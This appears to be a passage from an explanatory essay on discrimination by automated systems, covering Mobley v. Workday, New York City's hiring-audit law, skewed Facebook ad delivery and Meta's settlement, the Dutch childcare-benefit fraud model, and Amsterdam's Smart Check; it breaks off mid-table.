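Suppose 100 employers each reject 90 per cent of a group of equally qualified applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 reject a particular applicant is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If they all use the same score, which depends only on the applicant, and the same cut-off, the chance is 90 per cent. Each employer rejects the same number of people either way, so none could discover the difference from its own records, but the vendor could by comparing results across its customers.

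Real tools fall between these extremes, because they compare applicants with particular jobs and employers set them up differently. But any shared fault makes employers reject the same applicants more often than they would by chance. This harms an applicant much more than losing one job would, even if the tool's average error is small.

A long run of rejections does not prove such a fault. If 100 employers each reject 98 per cent of applicants and decide independently, an ordinary applicant has a 13 per cent chance of being rejected by all of them.

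### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California company that sells software for handling job applications. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, including for a job that closely matched the one he was already doing as a contractor. He also says he applied for another job at 12.55 a.m. and was rejected by 1.50 a.m.

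Mobley claims the software has a disparate impact on Black, older and disabled applicants. The proxies he describes resemble those in Amazon's tool. His résumé showed his graduation year, 1995, and his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on them.

At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they make a plausible claim. Judge Rita Lin found that they did. She reasoned that 100 rejections across many industries were comparable to one employer rejecting 100 qualified people like Mobley, and that Workday was the common factor. She let the case continue but did not decide whether the software discriminated. A rejection within an hour suggests an automated decision, but the cause could have been a simple rule set by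 the employer.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

Workday argued that federal employment discrimination law did not apply to it because it was a software vendor. The relevant statutes cover employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do themselves. According to the complaint, Workday's customers had handed it the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

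The ruling does not make every software company liable. If an employer sorts workers by age in a spreadsheet and refuses everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision. Lin contrasted this with software that itself recommends or rejects people.

She also described a gap that would exist without this theory. Suppose a vendor programmed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers used it without knowing this. The employers would have no discriminatory intent, and the vendor would not count as an employer, so it seems nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

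Lin dismissed two other theories. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it found candidates for employers. She also ruled that he had not alleged facts suggesting Workday intended to discriminate, because awareness of a harmful effect does not amount to intent. She said the intent claim could be revived if evidence emerged.

### From one applicant to thousands

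In May 2025, the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. People aged 40 or over can join if they have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and three conditions hold. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application; the result must not have been a recommendation to hire them; and either the employer must have received that result or the software must have rejected them automatically.

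Preliminary certification has a low standard of proof, and its only immediate effect is to let the plaintiffs notify others who might join the case. Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers could switch off the AI features. Lin answered that whether the system disadvantages older people is a question common to everyone it scored. She added that a person could be injured by competing on unequal terms, even if they would not have got the job.

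The best-known number in the case comes from Workday's objection that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period. The figure covers all rejected applications, with no breakdown by whether the AI had scored them or whether the applicants were over 40.

On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed the plaintiffs to sue under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Under that law Workday can be liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin kept a claim that the tools screen people out based on signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. In July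 she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of people who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this request and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their claims individually, which few could afford over one lost job.

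### Workday's answer

Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that its tools make no hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". But Amazon's models could disadvantage women without data on applicants' sex, so leaving out protected traits does not rule out a disparate impact. Amazon's failure does not show that Workday's tools have such an impact, either.

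In the November filings, Workday raises more specific objections. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. The challenged features came from two different companies, used different training data, and work only if a customer switches them on. The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. The expert also did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others had handed over did not include it.

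Workday's strongest argument is that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If this is accurate, Mobley's run of rejections is weaker evidence against the AI, because the AI cannot explain rejections by employers that did not use it. The tools could still be biased, because when almost every application fails, a moderate difference in people's chances would not show up in a list of failures. A proper test would compare the scores or interview rates of similarly qualified older and younger applicants at the employers that used the AI.

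Workday says it has tested its products and confirmed that they do not harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot check those tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. This protection is defensible, since companies might avoid testing if opponents could use every bad result against them. But a vendor that keeps its tests secret cannot expect the public to accept them as evidence that its product is fair.

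Control is divided between Workday, which can change the models and compare results across employers, and each employer, which decides whether to switch a feature on and how much to rely on it. Lin has ruled that Workday can be liable in principle, but no court has yet found that its tools harmed older, Black, female or disabled applicants, or that it acted as an agent in any particular rejection.

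### New York City's audit law

New York City tries to make such evidence public before anyone sues. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated employment decision tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, according to Mills's (2026) *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

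The central measure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30 per cent of white applicants and 24 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.8. Auditors must calculate this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. An audit could therefore meet every requirement without testing for the age discrimination Mobley alleges. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

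Combining results from different jobs can make a hiring tool look fairer than it is. Stanford research found that a tool can pass an audit of its overall results and still systematically screen people out, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
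|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.5 |
| Warehouse | 250 of 500 (50%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 1.0 |
| Both together | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1.0 |

The combined figures look perfectly equal, although Black engineers were half as likely as white engineers to pass.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit found the enforcement "ineffective" because of problems in handling complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one possible violation among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17, according to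 RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, but better reviews of published audits will not cover employers that publish nothing. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, and applicants often do not know that software has screened them. Applicants who do not know this have no reason to file a complaint. To find employers that do not disclose their use of AI, the department would have to ask companies which tools they use or get customer lists from vendors.

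## Job and housing advertisements on Facebook

Screening software like Workday's can reject only people who apply, and many people apply because they saw an advertisement. Researchers found that Facebook showed job and housing advertisements to very different mixes of men and women, or of Black and white users, even when the advertiser had asked to reach all of these groups.

### Choosing an audience and reaching it

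Online advertising has two steps, targeting and delivery. In targeting, the advertiser writes the advertisement, sets a budget and chooses an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. In delivery, the platform decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. A small budget pays for far fewer views than there are people in the audience, so the platform has a lot of choice.

The first complaints of discrimination were about targeting. In 2016 ProPublica's reporters placed housing advertisements that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". In 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code. These limits did not change how Facebook delivered advertisements. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination through optimization* that such limits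 can make delivery matter more, because advertisers who cannot narrow their audience give the platform more say over who sees their advertisements.

### The auction for each view

Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an advertisement, it holds an auction among the advertisements aimed at that user. The one with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

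total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Facebook usually also sets the bid for the advertiser, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose an employer bids $2 per click for a job advertisement, and every advertisement has the same quality score. The job advertisement can fail to reach women for two reasons.

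| | Predicted click rate | Value of the job advertisement | Value of the best rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions differ: a man | 2% | 4 cents | 3 cents | Job |
| Predictions differ: a woman | 1% | 2 cents | 3 cents | Rival |
| Prices differ: a man | 2% | 4 cents | 3 cents | Job |
| Prices differ: a woman | 2% | 4 cents | 5 cents | Rival |

Either way, only men see the job. Each auction has a single winner, so a modest difference in predictions or prices can produce a very large difference in who sees an advertisement. The results of real auctions are less extreme, because predictions and rival bids vary from person to person.

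### The price of reaching women

In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that was meant to reach men and women equally. Fewer women than men saw it. Women who saw it clicked more often than men did, so a lack of interest among women is an unlikely explanation. They concluded that other advertisers were paying more to reach younger women, especially those aged 25 to 34 according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute. An algorithm that chose the cheapest views therefore showed the advertisement to more men.

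Ali and colleagues tested this explanation by running one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. At very low budgets, more than 55 per cent of the people who saw it were men, compared with less than 45 per cent at high budgets. Since only the budget changed, this is strong evidence that price alone can skew delivery. An employer with a small budget may therefore reach fewer women without knowing it.

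### What Facebook predicted from a picture

Ali and colleagues then kept the budget and target audience constant and changed the advertisement. The people shown one for bodybuilding were more than 75 per cent men, and those shown one for cosmetics were more than 90 per cent women. When the advertisements contained only a link to a website, the audiences were 48 per cent men for bodybuilding and 40 per cent men for cosmetics. Adding the headline and text made little difference, but adding the picture brought back the large gap.

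Two experiments suggest that Facebook was not just responding to more men clicking on the bodybuilding advertisement. In one, the researchers swapped the pictures about six and a half hours into the run. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women who saw the advertisements had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

In the other experiment, the researchers took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made copies that were 98 per cent transparent. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture's data. When the target audience was every adult user in the United States, men made up about 58 per cent of the people shown the invisible "male" pictures and about 44 per cent of those shown the invisible "female" ones. The visible originals produced similar results. Users could not have been reacting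 to the invisible pictures, so Facebook's software must have been classifying them and predicting who would be interested.

The same thing happened with job advertisements. The researchers advertised eleven kinds of work, with five pictures for each, to the same people at the same time, so every advertisement faced the same competition. This rules out price as the reason for the differences between them. Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an advertisement, so the researchers inferred it from location. They used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience with white voters from some areas and Black voters from others.

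- Advertisements for lumber jobs went to more than 90 per cent men and more than 70 per cent white users.
- Those for janitors went to more than 65 per cent women and more than 75 per cent Black users.
- In the most extreme cases, an advertisement for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 per cent women, and one for taxi drivers an audience that was 75 per cent Black.

Housing advertisements showed little skew by gender, but their audiences ranged from about 51 to 72 per cent Black, depending on the kind of home. The researchers ran these advertisements themselves, and a real lumber company's advertisements might reach a different mix of people. Still, the gaps are so large that it would be surprising if real employers' advertisements showed no skew at all.

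### Similar jobs at different companies

Facebook could reply that lumberjacks and janitors need different skills, and that it showed each job to the people most likely to be qualified. US law lets employers prefer applicants with the qualifications a job requires. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defence by comparing jobs that require similar qualifications at companies whose workforces differ.

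| Job | Employer expected to attract more men | Employer expected to attract more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% of drivers are women | Instacart: over 50% |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff | Netflix: 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 17.9% in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: 62% in jewellery shops |

Each pair ran three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. In every Facebook run of every pair, the advertisement for the company or industry with more women also had more women in its audience. Somebody qualified to deliver groceries is presumably qualified to deliver pizza, so qualifications cannot explain the result.

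On LinkedIn, only one of the nine runs showed a significant difference, and it barely passed the threshold. But the samples were small, and the researchers could not infer the gender of 31 to 44 per cent of the viewers. In one run, among viewers whose gender could be inferred, women accounted for 54 per cent of the views of the Instacart advertisement and 49 per cent of those for Domino's. That gap is 1.59 times its standard error, below the 1.96 needed for significance. LinkedIn's delivery was clearly less skewed than Facebook's, but the test could have missed a small skew.

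The researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for each job. An employer that asks for likely applicants may make the skew worse, but it cannot reliably avoid it by choosing another goal.

### Stereotype or real interest?

When the campaign group Global Witness complained to British regulators, a Facebook spokesperson defended the system by saying that it tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". The studies show that Facebook predicts different levels of interest, but they do not show whether those predictions are right.

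Identifying the source of the skew requires three quantities for each group: the click rate Facebook predicts, the rate at which the group would really click if everyone in it saw the advertisement, and the value of the best rival advertisement. If the best rival is worth more for women than for men, the skew comes from price. If the predicted click rate is lower for women and the real rate is lower by the same amount, the skew comes from a real difference in interest. If the predicted rate is lower for women but the real rate is not, Facebook has learned a stereotype that is false even on average.

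We cannot settle this with Ali and colleagues' click rates, because those come from people Facebook had already picked as likely to be interested. Facebook could measure c by showing job advertisements to a random sample of users and comparing the clicks. I suspect both explanations are partly true. Women may on average be less interested in lumber work, but I find it harder to believe that they care so much whether they deliver pizza or groceries.

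Even a correct average would be a poor reason to hide a job from a particular woman who wants it.

### From the advertisement to the next set of data

People who never see a job advertisement are less likely to apply, and so to be hired. If mostly men see the advertisement, most of the people hired may be men. Records of who applied and who was hired will then make it look like a man's job, as the résumés did for Amazon's hiring tool.

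A shorter feedback loop may run inside the platform. Suppose Facebook shows a job to 900 men and 100 women, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of clicking. On average, nine men and one woman will click, but there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that no woman will. A system that learned only from this advertisement could then predict that women are not interested. If it then showed the job to even fewer women, it would collect little data that could correct the error. The police forecasts had a similar weakness, because officers could discover crimes only where they patrolled.

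The skew in delivery and the effect of an ad's picture are well established. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann suggest that Facebook's predictions reflect existing workforces because of the data it trains them on, but they could not see those data. None of these studies tracked whether users applied or who got the job. The effect on applications is probably smaller than the effect on views, since people also hear about jobs from friends and job boards.

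Users have little chance of correcting the skew themselves. Ali and colleagues note that anyone can buy a newspaper aimed at other readers and see its advertisements, but a Facebook user cannot easily find out which advertisements the platform has withheld from them.

### Who controlled delivery

Facebook told a court that its advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". It was relying on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Ali and colleagues call Facebook's claim misleading, and their experiments support them, because ads with identical instructions from the advertiser reached very different audiences.

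The advertisers who bid up the price of reaching young women may have done nothing wrong. An employer with a small budget may not know that its advertisement isn't reaching them. Only Facebook could see the whole process and change it. It also had good reason to know about the problem by 2019, when the studies by Ali and colleagues and by Lambrecht and Tucker were both public.

### The 2022 settlement

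The US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook in March 2019. Facebook answered that the department had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system caused discrimination. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, settled a housing case with the Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements.

Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares two groups of people while an advertisement is running. One is the eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have recently seen advertisements on Meta's platforms. The other is the actual audience. Here "variance" has a special meaning:

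variance = ½ × Σ |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|

The sum runs over the groups, such as men and women, and each share is a share of views, not people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men get only 40 per cent of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. To bring the variance to zero, the system would have to move a tenth of all views from women to men.

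Meta's system adjusts who sees an ad by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular users. The part that changes bids does not receive any individual's gender or race. Meta measures the overall result using the gender users report and an estimate of race based on surname and ZIP code. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that, if the system works, the result is the same as if it had used gender and race directly. Because the system corrects the outcome, it can counteract a skew caused by either prices or predictions.

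The settlement set numerical targets. For example, variance by gender must be no more than 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and variance by estimated race must meet the same limit for 81 per cent of them.

### Did the new system work?

In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta reported significant improvements in its own simulations and tests. Imana, Shen and colleagues carried out the first independent test on real advertisements. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf, insurance and university courses, and labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the system on.

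For race, variance was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10 per cent in all 18 with it. For gender, it was usually below 5 per cent even without the system. The researchers did not know the true eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements that used the system. Comparing those advertisements with their own average may make the system look somewhat better than it is, but the audiences clearly changed.

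Advertisements that used the system reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. In four of six tests with a hair-product advertisement, fewer people in both groups saw it. This is levelling down, in which a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains.

The cost was avoidable. When the researchers split a budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they generally reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did. Most advertisers could not do this because they do not know their audience's race, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes. It would then have to sort users openly by race and gender, which could raise the problem of disparate treatment.

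The settlement's targets are also easier to meet than they sound. An advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero, because the measure counts views, not people. Meta is allowed to leave a share of advertisements uncorrected, and it could choose the largest. Using data on political advertisements, Imana, Shen and colleagues calculate that the largest 19 per cent account for 78.9 per cent of all views. They do not show that Meta has left the largest ones uncorrected. The outside reviewer, whom Meta pays, would find it hard to rule out errors in the underlying figures, because it runs no test advertisements and works from totals that Meta supplies.

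The settlement did not cover jobs. In December 2022, Real Women in Trucking (2022) filed a charge with the federal employment discrimination agency, accusing Meta of gender and age discrimination in job advertising. Meta has voluntarily extended its system to job and credit advertisements, but apparently in a weaker form. The hair-product advertisement went to an audience that was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the system, 43 to 44 per cent Black when the researchers labelled it as housing, and 55 to 60 per cent Black when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement. The researchers tested only one advertisement this way, with three repeats, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the results suggest that Meta made a larger correction where the law required one.

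### The Dutch and French decisions

Global Witness tested job advertisements in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. According to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, 91 per cent of the people shown the advertisements for mechanics were men. Unlike the comparison of Domino's with Instacart, these tests did not control for qualifications, but two European equality bodies still found them persuasive.

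On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job advertisements to Dutch users, as MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact and does not require intent. The Institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to KVIA, an American television station.

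The women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann brought the Dutch case. Berty Bannor of the group said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) that Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used gender, along with age, interests and location, to decide who saw which advertisement. The Institute did not find discrimination by age. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

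France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion about gender on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to explain how. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said in NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

Neither decision has the force of a court judgment or sets numerical targets like those in the American settlement. Meta would find it hard to argue that it cannot comply, because it already corrects ad delivery by gender in the United States using information that users provide. Anadolu Ajansı covered the dispute again in October 2026, nine months after the French deadline, and reported no changes by Meta in response to either decision.

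## Fraud scoring of benefit claimants in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority scored applications for childcare benefit with a discriminatory model that treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The law and the officials who enforced it caused most of the harm, although people often describe the scandal as one about an algorithm. Amsterdam later tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications and abandoned it after a trial.

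### How a small mistake became a large debt

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of registered daycare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the state covers up to 96 per cent of the cost for families with low incomes and 33.3 per cent for those with high incomes. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a family can end up owing money.

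Paying before checking also makes fraud easier. In one notorious case, a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the tax authority's methods in 2020. According to its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, political choices had pushed the tax authority towards fighting fraud since 2011, and the Bulgarian case added to the pressure. The tax authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new methods. Amnesty International points out that this gave it a reason to take money back whether or not the accusation was correct.

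The rules allowed the tax authority to reclaim the whole benefit if a signature was missing from the daycare contract, or if the parents had paid their own share late or incompletely. For example, if a year of daycare cost €12,500, the state might pay €12,000 of it for a poor family and leave the parents to pay €500. If they paid only €300, the tax authority would demand the full €12,000 back over a €200 shortfall. A rich family that made the same mistake would have to repay about €4,160, because it had received less.

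A second rule covered parents whom an official had already labelled as fraudsters. If they had received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the tax authority assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. It then refused to let them repay in instalments. Some families lost their homes. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

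The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld demands for full repayment until October 2019, when it changed its interpretation of the law.

### What the model added

None of those steps required a model, but the tax authority used one to choose which applications officials would check. It trained the model on past applications known to be correct or incorrect, and kept adding new examples. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and daycare, to give each application a score between 0 and 1. Officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand each month. They could not see which indicators had produced a score, so they could not have explained it to the parents.

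A high score could delay a payment and lead to a request for documents. If the documents were in order, the family received its money, including back payments; otherwise, the repayment rules applied.

The model was trained to predict incorrect applications, which are a poor measure of fraud. Under such strict rules, a parent who misunderstood a form could be among the examples it was trained to flag. A model trained on such examples could single out people who struggle with Dutch paperwork, even without data on their citizenship.

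It did have data on their citizenship. The director of the benefits department said that lacking Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score but was never enough on its own for a high score. Citizenship had some relevance, because foreigners can claim the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the tax authority could have used less intrusive data and that the indicator was discriminatory.

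The Dutch government told Amnesty International in August 2021 that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. This defence is weak because asking whether somebody is Dutch still divides people by nationality. The finance ministry had also accepted the data protection authority's findings almost a year earlier.

At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected about 7,000 between the start of 2013 and October 2018, when the tax authority removed the citizenship indicator. The true number may be higher, because the tax authority also said that in principle it checked every application that scored above 0.8. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Some may not have qualified, but the gap between 7,000 and 42,000 suggests that many families came under suspicion in other ways. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports probably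 overstates the case when it writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that an algorithm played a leading role in the scandal.

Officials also searched by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. They referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". People from the Dutch Caribbean islands are Dutch citizens, and the model counted applicants as non-Dutch only if they had no Dutch nationality, so the citizenship indicator cannot explain why officials suspected these families. The indicator was removed in 2018, but the tax authority formally stopped searching by nationality only in June 2019.

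### How selective checks produce skewed records

According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision that fined the finance minister, the minister explained that the tax authority had included citizenship in the model because of what officials had found in earlier checks. Those findings would be reasonable evidence only if the checks had covered Dutch and foreign applicants in the same way.

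Suppose 9,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and one in ten applications in each group contains an error. Officials check 300 randomly chosen applications from each group.

| | Dutch applicants | Foreign applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with errors | 900 | 100 |
| Checked | 300 | 300 |
| Errors found | 30 | 30 |
| Errors found, as a share of those checked | 10% | 10% |
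| Errors found, as a share of all applications | 0.3% | 3% |

Foreign parents are a tenth of the applicants but account for half of the recorded errors. If the tax authority assumes that every unchecked application is correct, foreign parents appear nine times as likely to make errors. A model trained on those records would send officials more applications from foreign parents to check, as with the police patrols in the urn model. If the tax authority counts only the applications it checked, the two groups have equal error rates. But officials could still create a false difference by examining foreign parents' papers more strictly.

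The search of Ghanaians had the same flaw on a larger scale. Officials examined at least 40 times as many people as the alert covered, so they were bound to find more errors among Ghanaians than if they had followed up only the alert.

Investigators documented several parts of this loop: earlier checks led to the citizenship indicator, the tax authority used the model to choose whom to check next, and it kept adding new examples to the training data. These facts suggest, but do not prove, that the loop made the bias worse over time. To measure any such effect, the tax authority would have to check a random sample of all applications and compare the errors it found with those the model predicted.

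The tax authority recorded signs of possible fraud in a separate list, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which eventually held entries on more than 244,000 people. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) found that when officials investigated an entry, they generally did not record the result there. Someone they had cleared could therefore still look like a suspect to the next official. The tax authority also consulted the list when it built risk models, so an unfounded suspicion could have affected how it scored other people.

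### Resignation, fines and compensation

The tax authority had many chances to stop. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for treating 232 families disproportionately harshly.

The data protection authority had received a tip-off about the use of nationality that April. It asked the tax authority, which replied in July that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of benefits admitted that this reply had not been entirely correct. Whether somebody lied or did not know, the wrong answer helped to hide a practice that continued for more than a year after the question.

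In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the treatment of the parents an unprecedented injustice. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, which was a public admission of political responsibility but did not pay anybody's debts. It stayed on as a caretaker government, as Dutch cabinets do until a new one takes office. Wopke Hoekstra was still finance minister when the data protection authority addressed its first fine to him in November 2021.

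The first fine, of €2.75 million, covered three violations: keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file, using citizenship in the risk model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. The second, of €3.7 million, concerned the FSV. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022) lists the six violations behind it, including having no legal basis for the list (€1 million) and keeping incorrect and outdated information (€750,000). In the second decision, the data protection authority blamed years of carelessness and negligence by the Tax Administration, the ministry's senior officials and the minister.

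A fine on a ministry is an odd punishment, because taxpayers pay it, including the parents whom the ministry wronged. The fine's main value was probably the findings of fact that came with it. The minister accepted the findings on nationality, so parents no longer had to prove to a sceptical government that the discrimination had happened.

Compensation cost the state far more. It promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, and 19,000 parents had received that sum or more by June 2021, a total of at least €570 million. A flat payment spares families from documenting every loss, but some parents still faced years of waiting. Amnesty International objects that the scheme did nothing specific for those whom the tax authority had selected partly because of their nationality. A foreign parent who had suffered discrimination would receive the same amount as a Dutch parent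 with the same debts who had not.

Holders of public office bore the fines and the resignation. In January 2021 public prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority, according to a report in the newspaper Trouw cited by Amnesty International. That decision did not clear the officials of blame. An official advisory committee had concluded that the benefits department deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and overstepped them, which sounds closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake. But when legislators, managers, caseworkers and judges have each contributed, it is difficult to say which person caused a particular family's ruin.

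### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city wanted to avoid repeating the childcare scandal. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw that the Pulitzer Center (2025) republished, describes the project from its design to its end.

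A caseworker in Amsterdam normally reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped a model would do this first screening better, so that investigators would examine fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

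Like Amsterdam, the tax authority had stated good intentions. Its director of benefits had said that the childcare model was also meant to catch mistakes early and spare families large repayments.

The city's methods were much more careful, however. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model that shows how each characteristic affects the score. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, describes a procedure in which one employee would check whether a flagged case deserved investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision.

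The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so they covered only people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. The labels also depended on the judgment of the staff who applied them.

### Which applicants should bear the mistakes?

Amsterdam had to decide what a fair model would be. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four possible measures of fairness for the original model.

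| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
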